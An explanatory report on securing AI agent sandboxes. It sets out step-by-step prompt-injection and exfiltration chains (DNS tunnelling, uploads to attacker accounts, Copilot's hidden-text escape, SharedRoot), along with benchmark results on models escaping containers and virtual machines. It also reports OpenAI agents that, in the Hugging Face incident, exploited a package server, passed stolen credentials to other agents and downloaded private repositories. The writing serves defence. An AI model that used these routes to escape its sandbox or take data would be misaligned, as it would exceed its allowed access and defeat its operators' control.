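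Google recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own account that has only the permissions the LLM agent needs. Code inside the LLM agent can still obtain that account's credentials, but an attacker who steals them would get access to perhaps one storage bucket instead of all of them. The customer has to create the account, choose its permissions and attach it to the LLM agent.

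## How a recovered secret leaves the sandbox

Code that has read a token can use it immediately. In the running example, hostile Python could delete the employee's files with the forwarded token without sending anything to the attacker. To read her files or keep the token for later, the attacker has to get data out of the sandbox. The harness may return the data as ordinary program output, or the code may send it over the network.

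### Output that reaches the attacker

A secret can still leave by the first route when the network is off, because the model reads whatever the code prints. A model following planted instructions can then copy a printed token into a chat reply, a comment or a file.

The attacker must be able to read wherever the token ends up. The supplier who hid an instruction in the spreadsheet can't see the employee's chat, so a token printed there reaches only her and the company's logs. The supplier could read it if the assistant wrote it into a report that she sent back, or saved it in a folder both companies use. A reply could also contain a link with the token in its address, and clicking it would send the token to the attacker's server.

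On a public software project, anyone can read what the agent posts. Help Net Security describes an attack that Meged, the Novee Security engineer, ran against three vendors' own projects in their default configurations. A stranger proposes a change with a tidy bug report in its description. The agent takes shell commands from the description, gets them approved, runs them and posts the output on the thread. The maintainer may not see it until the next morning. Meged obtained secrets from Anthropic's project.

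Meged attributes the flaw to combining two decisions that are reasonable separately. The harness approves a command because the command looks safe, and it publishes the output by default. A reviewer who checks either step alone would find nothing wrong. A network monitor wouldn't help either, because the agent posts through the channel it uses for normal work.

A harness can scan output for text that looks like a credential, but Microsoft's researchers got a slightly altered key past GitHub's scanner. Limiting who can see the output is more dependable. For example, when a stranger triggers a job, a project could keep the output private until a maintainer has read it. This makes the agent slower to answer outsiders, which some projects may not accept.

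### What a destination allowlist checks

A sandbox with network access often has an *allowlist*, a list of the destinations its code may contact. NVIDIA considers limits on network access mandatory for coding agents but only recommends keeping secrets away from them. According to its guidance, blocking arbitrary sites prevents data theft unless the attacker has a further exploit. This is true of the simplest attack, in which the Python code sends the token to the attacker's own website, but researchers have also taken data out through destinations the operator had approved, without breaking the filter.

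The filter first has to work out where a connection is going. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, compared several methods for doing this when it added an allowlist to its product, and each method leaves something unchecked.

| What the filter checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|
| Name lookups | Connections to a numeric address, which need no lookup |
| Numeric addresses | Which of the many sites at one address the program wants |
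| Web requests sent through a proxy | Other traffic, such as database connections |
| The server name at the start of an encrypted connection | The account, the function and the data involved |
| The full request, after decryption | What the server does with the request afterwards |

Vercel chose to filter traffic by server name. Nearly all internet traffic now uses TLS, the standard form of encryption, and a program that opens a TLS connection normally sends the server's name before encryption begins. The filter can therefore check many kinds of traffic without decrypting it.

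For closer control, a developer can have the firewall match a request's path, method or headers, according to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. Encryption hides these details, so the firewall has to decrypt the request first. Finding out which paths and methods the agent needs also takes far more work than listing a domain.

Vercel gives a sandbox unrestricted internet access unless the developer sets a policy. The strictest setting blocks all outgoing traffic, including name lookups. Vercel says this reduces the chance of data theft when an agent works on private data, but the code can still include a secret in the output it returns.

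A developer can also change the network policy while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests opening the network to install packages, closing it before untrusted code runs, and reopening it to send results once the user has approved. Packages can run code as they install, so the developer should supply tokens only after closing the network. Reopening the network is riskier, because hostile code may have left a process running that can then send out whatever it has collected.

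### Name lookups in AgentCore's sandbox mode

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter can run code in a public mode with full internet access, a VPC mode in which the customer decides what the code can reach, or a sandbox mode that AWS first described as complete isolation. Unit 42 found that DNS lookups could carry data out of sandbox mode, and BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) shows that they could also carry an attacker's commands in.

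Before a program connects to a site, it usually looks up the site's numeric address in the *domain name system* (DNS). It queries a nearby DNS server, and if that server doesn't have the answer, it queries a server controlled by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore see the names that programs look up under it. Hostile code can put a piece of a token into such a name, and ordinary DNS servers will carry it to the attacker's server, which can return instructions for the code in its answer. The sandbox never connects to the attacker's server directly, so a filter that blocks only direct connections doesn't stop the exchange.

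BeyondTrust's researchers tried to contact their own server from an interpreter in sandbox mode. The connection failed, but the DNS lookup for the server's name reached them. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so the researchers built a two-way channel for sending commands and reading the results. They then used the interpreter's role to open storage buckets and copy out invented customer records and keys.

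The channel was slow because each lookup carried at most 60 characters of encoded output. Stealing a large database this way would be tedious, but credentials are short. An encoded token of 1,200 characters would need only 20 lookups.

#### AWS's response

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, but later that month it told the researchers it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December AWS said it would change the documentation instead, and in the new wording it promised only "limited external network access". AWS rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

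AWS said publicly that the service was operating as expected. Sandbox mode has to allow some name lookups so that code can find Amazon's S3 storage, but this does not explain why it had to allow lookups of any domain. Customers who relied on the original description had no reason to expect this gap, and AWS acknowledged that the report had prompted it to clarify the documentation.

AWS closed this route on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, and BeyondTrust now says that attackers can no longer use it to take data out. Accounts written in March are out of date on this point. For example, The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports AWS's earlier view that the lookups were intended functionality.

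#### VPC mode and a DNS firewall

AWS had advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode with a DNS firewall. A *virtual private cloud* (VPC) is a private network the customer controls. In this mode, the customer chooses which services the interpreter can contact and how it looks up domain names. The DNS firewall can refuse lookups of unapproved domains, and the customer can watch for unusual lookup patterns, such as a burst of long names under one domain.

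In VPC mode, the customer still has to set up the private connections to AWS services, the traffic rules and the DNS firewall. A firewall that blocks only domains with a bad reputation would probably miss one that an attacker registered the day before, so it is safer to allow only the few domains the agent needs. Vercel's sandbox takes a simpler approach and applies a single list of domains to both connections and DNS lookups.

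### Uploads to the attacker's own account

S3 stores files for anyone with an AWS account, including attackers. A filter that checks only whether a request is going to S3 can't distinguish the customer's storage from an attacker's. The same problem arises with any service that many people share, and it affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work.

Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can open a folder the user selects. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, but the folder may contain confidential files. Cowork's allowlist permitted connections to Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without it. Anthropic describes an attack that an outside party reported:

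1. The user's folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker.
2. Claude read the file, followed the instructions and opened other files in the folder.
3. Claude sent those files to Anthropic's file-upload service, using the attacker's key.
4. Cowork's network proxy confirmed that the request was going to Anthropic and let it through.
5. Anthropic's service stored the files in the account that the key belonged to, where the attacker could download them.

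The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed. But by allowing its own API address, Anthropic had allowed every function available there, including uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as limiting which destinations the sandbox could reach, and now suggests treating each entry as permission to use whatever functions that destination offers.

Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those carrying the session token issued to that machine. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The check happens inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other API customers.

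This check works even if the attacker's code can read the session token, because files uploaded with that token go to the user's own account, where the attacker can't see them. But the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so code that gained root there might be able to interfere with it. That would be harder if the proxy ran outside.

The data-analysis assistant in the running example needs similar protection. Its network rules allow connections to the file store, where the supplier may also have an account. Hostile Python could use the supplier's credentials to upload the session token there. A proxy that accepted only the employee's forwarded token would stop this. But if that token allows sharing, the code could still use it to share one of her folders with the supplier. The company would therefore have to block the sharing function as well.

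#### Approved developer tools in NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, an always-on AI assistant, inside a sandbox. Its network rules list the permitted domains and the programs that may contact each one. By default, git and GitHub's command-line tool may contact GitHub.

In *Thinking Outside The Box*, Pearl (2026) tested these rules for the security company Lasso. A user asked OpenClaw to build a price tracker from a code repository that Pearl had prepared. The agent installed the project, and a script in it used the approved tools to post OpenClaw's configuration file, which contained API keys in plain text, to Pearl's own GitHub project. As in the Cowork attack, the script included the attacker's credential. OpenClaw recognised the script as malicious only after the keys had been sent.

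Pearl also tested a malicious package that searched for permitted connections by itself. The package detected that it could reach the chat service Discord and repeatedly sent recent command history there. It also altered the assistant's standing instructions so that it would keep influencing later sessions. Blocking only one of these services would leave the attacker free to use the other.

Letting only approved programs connect to each domain stops other programs from connecting directly, but it didn't prevent either attack, because hostile code can launch an approved program as easily as the agent can.

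Pearl tested an early alpha release after making four changes. One installed GitHub's command-line tool, which the default rules permitted but the release didn't include. Another let Node, which runs JavaScript programs, connect to Discord. Pearl reports that later versions resolved three of the four issues. The changes resemble what an ordinary user would do to get the product working, so they don't invalidate the tests. However, the results may not describe current releases.

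According to Pearl, NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its disclosure programme. It added that NemoClaw uses its sandbox to limit the impact of prompt injection in such cases. The sandbox restricted where the data could go, but the stolen API keys work from any computer, so the restriction achieved little in this case.

Pearl concludes that fixed allowlists are fundamentally insufficient because they can't account for what an agent is trying to do. Lasso sells security products for AI, so this conclusion suits its business. A narrower rule, such as letting the tools write only to repositories the user had named, would have stopped the GitHub attack. The theft through Discord would have needed a separate limit.

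### Approved servers that pass data on

A filter that checks both the destination and the account can still miss data leaving through an approved server. If an attacker can make that server contact another machine, the server can forward the data there, outside the sandbox operator's view.

The security startup AIR found a way to get data out of Vercel Sandbox and published its research on 12 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the researchers exploited how servers handle digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. Code in the sandbox sent a specially made certificate to an approved server. While handling it, the server sent a request containing the data to a machine the researchers controlled. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so its traffic looked normal to the firewall.

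AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its position comes only from AIR. Hoffman said AIR had found no evidence of attacks but couldn't rule them out, and that the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

The problem is plausibly hard to fix, because the unwanted request comes from a server that Vercel may not control. Customers can reduce their exposure by approving fewer servers, or by blocking all network access while the sandbox contains secrets. Vercel had invited outside testing of this boundary two months earlier. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a two-week, $1 million bounty programme that covered attempts to defeat the sandbox firewall or break out of the virtual machine.

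In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an approved service. OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could contact an internal package server, which had internet access to download software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited flaws in this server to make it send other requests for them. They also used it to leave messages and stolen credentials for agents in other sandboxes. They then reached Hugging Face's production systems over the internet and, according to OpenAI, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

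Operators usually judge an allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they should also consider what the service can reach, since a workload that takes over the service gains the same access. A package server is a program with its own flaws, credentials and network connections, though it may look harmless because the sandbox only needs to download from it.

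OpenAI has since narrowed the list of approved destinations and begun to restrict indirect routes through shared services. It requires high-risk code to run behind two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also isolating or replacing the services that such code can still contact. An operator with fewer resources can often cut off the sandbox's access to the package server. If the company with the data-analysis assistant installs its charting library when it builds the sandbox image, the assistant does not need to download packages while handling the employee's files.

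## What containers and virtual machines keep apart, and how they have failed

Network rules restrict hostile code only while it stays inside the sandbox. If the code breaks out onto the host machine, it can use the host's connections, files and credentials. To prevent this, providers use several kinds of isolation, which differ mainly in how much of the host's software the code can reach.

### Five kinds of isolation

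A flaw in a kernel can let a program take over whatever that kernel controls, so a sandbox's security depends heavily on whether it uses the host's kernel or its own.

A *process-level sandbox* runs a program directly on the host and relies on the host's kernel to block certain actions. Claude Code uses the built-in Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Code in this sandbox can read files, can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. The sandbox adds almost no delay, and Anthropic reports that it cut permission prompts by 84%.

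Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents. They also depend on a runtime, the program that sets them up. In 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw called Leaky Vessels in runc, a widely used runtime. Runc left open a reference to a host folder, which a specially prepared container could use to reach the host's files.

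gVisor handles most system calls itself, so an attacker would usually have to find a flaw in gVisor before attacking the host's kernel. The extra step slows system calls down. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat product.

A microVM has its own kernel. The host runs a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that creates the virtual machine and simulates its hardware. An attacker has to break through that program or the host kernel beneath it. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon uses for its Lambda service, simulates only a few devices and starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds. A full virtual machine works the same way, but its monitor usually simulates more hardware, such as a display, and each simulated device adds code that could contain a flaw.

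| Isolation | Kernel the code uses | What a flaw in that kernel exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | The host's | The host | Someone must write rules that cover everything the system allows |
| Container | The host's | The host and every other container on it | A short start-up |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation of Linux | gVisor's own process, from which the attacker must still attack the host | Slower system calls and some incompatible programs |
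| MicroVM | Its own | The microVM and anything shared with it | A kernel to start and keep in memory for each sandbox |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | The virtual machine and anything shared with it | A longer start-up, more memory and more simulated hardware |

Providers can hide much of the start-up delay, as Microsoft does with a pool of pre-started sandboxes. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*, its newer microVM product starts in under a second. Companies may not expect the isolation that contains an agent to also hide what it is doing, but their security software usually can't see inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from its desktop agent afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

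The order of the table is only a rough ranking. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, treats containers as weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against them, because the ranking depends on the attack. Few measurements exist to settle such questions. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The case for microVMs rests mostly on their architecture, which lets hostile code reach less of the host's software and so should leave fewer flaws to find.

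### A secret inside the boundary

None of these five designs hides a secret placed inside the sandbox from code that runs there.

Suppose the company in the running example moves its data-analysis assistant from a container to a microVM. The forwarded token is still in the code runner's environment, and the attacker's Python reads it as before. The session token is still in the control process, where the microVM's kernel applies the same rules about users and memory as any other Linux kernel. The attacker can read one or both tokens and use them over permitted connections without attacking the microVM's boundary.

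If the control process ran outside the boundary, the boundary would protect the session token. But the company would then be relying on where it kept the token, and a container boundary might work nearly as well against an attacker who could not escape it.

### The Copilot escape

The sandbox in Microsoft 365 Copilot combined a container with a virtual machine. Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, isolated each session, according to Chu (2024), in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*. Lahav, of Rubrik Zero Labs, found a way from a document to the machine beneath the container:

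1. The victim uploads a Word document that looks like a routine form. A white shape hides a second set of instructions from the victim but not from Copilot.
2. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and runs the attacker's Python. Copilot refused code that openly inspected the sandbox, but it usually ran the same code when Lahav disguised it as an ordinary task.
3. The code becomes root inside the container. The script that started the sandbox ran as root, but the ordinary user could edit it.
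4. The code sends requests to a service on the host that helps download container images. The service ran as root and required no login. It also failed to check that the names callers supplied stayed within its own folder, so Lahav could make it write files elsewhere on the host and control most of their contents.
5. One of these files causes the host to load the attacker's program, which then runs as root.

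Root access inside the container helped Lahav's research more than it helped the escape. It let Lahav capture network traffic and trace the sandbox to Azure's dynamic sessions. The ordinary account could already reach the host service, although at first the service answered every request with "not found". Lahav identified the flaw only after renting the same infrastructure and sending the service millions of requests, and at one point set the project aside for a month.

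#### What held and what failed

Several protections worked. From inside the container, Lahav could not reach the internet, Azure's metadata service or other Copilot sessions. The host ran no other customers' containers. Lahav describes the host as a virtual machine and does not report breaking out of it, so the attack seems to have escaped the container but not the surrounding Hyper-V boundary.

The main failure was that the container shared the host's network, so code in the container could reach the host's services through localhost. Microsoft had also restricted the container's network access but not the host's, because the host needed the internet to download images. An attacker on the host could therefore connect to any server.

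#### What the attacker gained

With that connection, Lahav could copy any document that Copilot placed in the sandbox during the session. Most of a user's email, calendar and chats never enter the sandbox, which limited the data exposed.

Lahav later realised that an attacker could also use the connection to send instructions in. The hidden text in the document told Copilot to treat the program's output as new instructions and to send the results back to the sandbox. The attacker could then type a request, have Copilot carry it out with the victim's access to Microsoft 365, read the answer and repeat the process until Copilot reached its limit on turns. Rubrik calls the technique *remote prompt execution*.

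The attacker thus reached data that had never been in the sandbox, without stealing a token. The escape provided only the connection to the outside, and the attacker got access to the data because Copilot followed the instructions the program printed. A stronger boundary would not have stopped Copilot from following them. Lahav recorded the public demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so it simulates the internet connection, but the other steps are real.

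#### Microsoft's fixes

Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the flaw that gave root access inside the sandbox on 19 March and the host service in mid-April, and paid a bounty of $48,000.

The same service ran on machines in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which customers use to run their own containers. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, an advisory published in June, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists no known attacks. It tells AKS customers to install an updated machine image themselves. The advisory describes an attacker who controls a container configured to share the host's network. Lahav adds that an outsider could also exploit the flaw if they could trick a web application on such a machine into sending requests to the service.

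### How well models escape

Lahav is a specialist who spent months on this attack. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured whether AI models could find and use known weaknesses by themselves. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench.

Each test puts a model in a container inside a virtual machine, which keeps a model that escapes the container away from the researchers' own systems. The model succeeds if it submits a secret string stored in a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. The model has a command line and usually root access inside the container. Its instructions tell it to escape but not how.

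The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a weakness that the researchers put there on purpose:

- Four concern Kubernetes, the software that manages groups of containers.
- Eight concern the container's settings or its runtime. In one, the container can give orders to Docker, the program that creates containers, and can ask it for a new one with access to the host's disk.
- Six concern the kernel and the features that separate containers from it.

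Security experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to complete each one. Each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

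The stronger models did well on the two easiest levels, which mostly contain configuration mistakes that developers make in practice. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

GPT-5.2's score is oddly low for a newer model. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusals may also explain part of the low score. In the transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped early in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of all its attempts contained language that resembled a refusal. An attacker who got past these refusals might find the model more capable.

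#### Newer models

Within two months, the benchmark was too easy. The researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once. It failed 14 times, each time after crashing its own sandbox. Assuming it made the full 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two thirds. These models had 40 times the token budget of the earlier ones, so the improvement is not all due to better models.

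Every scenario contained a weakness and nobody was watching for attacks, so these percentages do not measure the chance that a model would escape from a well-run service. They show that a capable model will probably find a known weakness if the operator leaves one in place. The models also found four routes that the researchers had not planned, including default login details for the virtual machine. An operator who believes a container is correctly configured could have missed something similar.

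The researchers recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Copilot's sandbox was set up roughly this way, and the outer layer may have kept the escape from reaching other customers.

#### An escape from a virtual machine

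SandboxEscapeBench does not test escapes from virtual machines. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes such a test, in which a researcher at the security company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the researcher normally used as a sandbox. It ran on QEMU and KVM, the standard virtual-machine software for Linux, and the model escaped three times:

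1. It used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel.
2. After the researcher installed every available update, it used flaws that were public but whose fixes had not reached the Linux distribution, or that developers had not recognised as security problems.
3. After the researcher rebuilt QEMU from its latest source code, the model found several flaws that nobody had reported and used those.

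The model worked alone for hours, reading code and research papers and abandoning approaches that failed. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that even running it with a display adds more.

This was one researcher's test on one computer, and it did not cover Firecracker or Hyper-V. Firecracker leaves out most of the simulated hardware in QEMU, which should remove many possible flaws. But it also relies on KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, so it would not necessarily have stopped the first two escapes. The result supports choosing a smaller virtual machine and installing updates quickly, but it does not show that either would be enough against such a model.

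### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

An agent can also get code to run outside its sandbox without defeating the isolation. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven such cases, found by Pillar Security in coding tools that run on developers' own computers. In most, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it.

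Besides source code, a project folder can hold settings that control which commands an editor runs, or a copy of the Python program that the editor should use. If a malicious README file leads a sandboxed agent to change one of these, the sandbox permits the change because the file is inside the project. The editor then reads the file and runs the attacker's command with the developer's full access, including any login keys and cloud credentials on the computer.

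| Product | How the attacker's code ran outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension ran a Python program that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git, the version-control program, ran a helper named in settings that the agent wrote | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran a hook defined in the project folder | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI's list of safe commands included one with dangerous options | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
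| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service did work that the agent could not do itself | Fixed, according to Pillar |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task from settings that the agent wrote | Accepted, but Google lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | Google's sandbox rules for macOS left a route open | Accepted, but Google lowered its severity |

Google, which makes Antigravity, considered both flaws difficult to exploit because the victim must first trust a malicious project or fall for a trick. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The attacks do require the victim's involvement, but developers open unfamiliar projects as part of their job, and an agent's sandbox is supposed to protect them when one turns out to be malicious.

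Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. Rashidi notes that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required attacks to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of the tools and excluded attacks on their less restricted modes.

A virtual machine doesn't solve this problem if its files go back to the host. The data-analysis assistant in the running example returns a spreadsheet, and hostile Python could add a macro that runs when the employee opens the file on her laptop. The company could have the harness accept only formats that cannot contain programs. For developers' computers, Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval whenever an agent changes a file that other software runs automatically, and applying the agent's restrictions to any program that acts on its files.

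The Docker finding is closer to the Copilot escape, because in both cases sandboxed code could send requests to a more powerful service outside the sandbox, and that service did what the code could not. Operators can prevent this by blocking the sandbox's access to such services, which is easier than ensuring that every request the services accept is safe.

### Shared folders and SharedRoot

Anthropic's engineers wrote that Claude Cowork's virtual machine could access only two folders on the user's computer, the one the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that on Macs, root inside the virtual machine could access more than those two folders.

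The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes an attack that researchers named SharedRoot. The virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's file system, which only root inside the virtual machine was supposed to use. The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. Claude then exploited a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to become root. It could then use the connection to read and change any file the logged-in Mac user could access, including login keys and cloud credentials. The user saw no permission prompt.

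Cowork had already given the virtual machine access to the Mac's files, so the attack didn't need a flaw in Apple's virtual-machine software. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a flaw in that kernel normally exposes only the virtual machine. Here, only the rules inside that kernel protected the Mac's files, so the flaw exposed them too.

Anthropic had explained that it deliberately kept the protections inside the virtual machine minimal because the outer layers provided most of the security. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an earlier examination of the product, found that the main service inside the virtual machine ran as root with several standard hardening options switched off. This design is defensible if the outer layers can still contain an attacker who becomes root, but the shared file system meant that they could not.

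Even a narrow shared folder can be a security risk. A *symbolic link* is a file that points to another location, and one inside an approved folder can point outside it. Anthropic therefore recommends that software follow the link before checking the destination. Copilot's container also shared a folder with its host, and Lahav used it to read what the host service had written and later to pass commands between the sandbox and the host.

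#### Anthropic's reply

Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw exposed about 500,000 people who used Cowork on Macs. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix, though the next version ran in the cloud by default. People who kept running Cowork locally remained exposed unless they changed its configuration. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, found no confirmed attacks and noted that SharedRoot works only if several conditions hold, including a vulnerable kernel in the virtual machine.

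The number of people at risk has probably fallen since then. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that local sessions remain only for existing desktop installations and, on individual plans, only for tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026.

In a cloud session, code runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. When Claude needs a local file, it requests it through the desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected and checks permissions for each request. Code running as root in the sandbox therefore cannot directly access the Mac's file system. However, protection of the Mac now depends on the app's checks, and the user's files go to Anthropic's servers, which some companies may not accept.

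### Whether custom parts fail first

Anthropic's engineers concluded from their own products that widely used isolation software is stronger than anything a company builds around it. In the deployments they describe, gVisor, the virtual-machine software and Linux's system-call filters held, but Anthropic's custom proxy failed.

The Copilot escape fits this well: Hyper-V apparently held, while Microsoft's start-up script and host service failed. The Hugging Face incident also fits, at least in part. Bhardwaj had argued that OpenAI should use microVMs instead of containers or gVisor, but The Stack points out that the weakness was a bridge across the sandbox's perimeter (the package server).

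Pillar's findings fit Anthropic's rule less neatly, because Git, Docker and Seatbelt are all mature and mostly did what their developers intended. The agent vendors had wrongly assumed that an agent confined to the project folder could not influence these tools. SharedRoot also fits only partly, since it needed both a flaw in the Linux kernel, one of the most closely examined programs in the world, and a sharing arrangement that turned the flaw into access to the Mac. These cases suggest a broader rule: the places where a sandbox connects to something else tend to fail before the isolation does, whether or not the company wrote the software on the other side.

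The Trail of Bits test contradicts both versions of the rule. Attackers and defenders have studied QEMU and the Linux kernel for years, and the model still got through them with no custom component to exploit. Leaky Vessels is an older example of a flaw in standard isolation software.

The pattern in the other cases may also depend on who was looking for flaws. Attackers usually start with the parts of a sandbox that few others have examined, because those are the easiest to break, so mature software can look solid while still having many flaws. A model that can search the software's public source code for hours makes those flaws much easier to find, so Anthropic's rule could become less reliable as models improve.

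For now, a company with limited time should review its own scripts, shared folders and reachable services first, since most of the published escapes went through them. It should not build its own isolation in response to the Trail of Bits result, because home-made software would be easier for a capable model to attack. It can reduce the simulated hardware, install kernel updates quickly, and keep valuable credentials off the host so that an attacker who escapes finds little to take.

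Strong isolation can be expensive even for a leading developer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code, and it says meeting its new security standards has brought great cost and delays. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI checked each workload before letting it resume, and had to move many to more secure environments first.

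## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, but the agent still has to log in to other services. Developers can handle this with a *credential broker*, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to requests it approves. Code in the sandbox uses either a *placeholder*, which is dummy text that takes the credential's place, or a token that only the broker accepts.

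The harness's own key for calling the model needs similar protection, as the attacks on Claude Code's GitHub Action showed.

### How a broker handles a request

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs. A proxy on the host machine intercepts the agents' web requests and checks whether each one matches a service for which the user has stored a credential. If it does, the proxy writes the credential into the header that the service expects. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key contains placeholder text such as "proxy-managed", so programs that require a key at startup can still run.

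Suppose the company in the running example adopts this design. The harness gives the employee's forwarded token to a broker, along with the identity of her session, and the code runner receives only a placeholder. A request for one spreadsheet then goes as follows:

1. The Python program puts the placeholder in a request to the file store, just as it would a real token.
2. The sandbox's network rules direct the request to the broker.
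3. The broker decrypts the request. To do so, it presents its own certificate in place of the file store's, and the program accepts this because the company has set up the sandbox to trust the broker.
4. The broker works out which session sent the request and checks whether that session may make it.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the employee's token and sends the request to the real file store over a new encrypted connection.
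6. The file store checks the token and returns the spreadsheet, which the broker passes to the sandbox.

Step 3 lets the broker read everything in the exchange, including the spreadsheet. Docker's proxy also decrypts traffic this way for the sites where it inserts credentials, according to *Docker Sandboxes*, part of the documentation for Varlock, another secrets tool.

#### What a full memory read would find

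If hostile code became root and copied the memory of every process in the sandbox, it would find the placeholder and the spreadsheets but not the forwarded token. The placeholder would be useless on another computer, as long as the broker serves only the company's own sandboxes.

The copy would still contain the control process's session token. The provider put that token there to run the sandbox, so the company's broker has no effect on it. The provider has to move the token out of the sandbox or limit what it can do, as OpenAI did with its readable environment key.

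Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a similar real case. When a customer's software connected to a sandbox rented from Daytona, it passed the customer's API credential to a process inside, which held it in memory. The default image let users become root without a password, so anyone with a command line in the sandbox could read the credential and impersonate the customer's account. Daytona fixed the flaw on 9 April 2026, the day a researcher reported it. Running the harness on a separate machine would not have prevented the exposure, because the connection carried the credential into the sandbox.

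#### Requests that need other handling

A placeholder works when a program sends its credential unchanged in a web request. Docker inserts credentials into encrypted requests and forwards unencrypted ones without them. A program that signs its requests with a secret key, as programs using Amazon's cloud do, cannot use a placeholder because a signature made with it would be invalid. The broker would have to sign the requests instead.

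Docker handles SSH logins in a comparable way, by letting code in the sandbox request signatures from the ssh-agent program on the user's computer.

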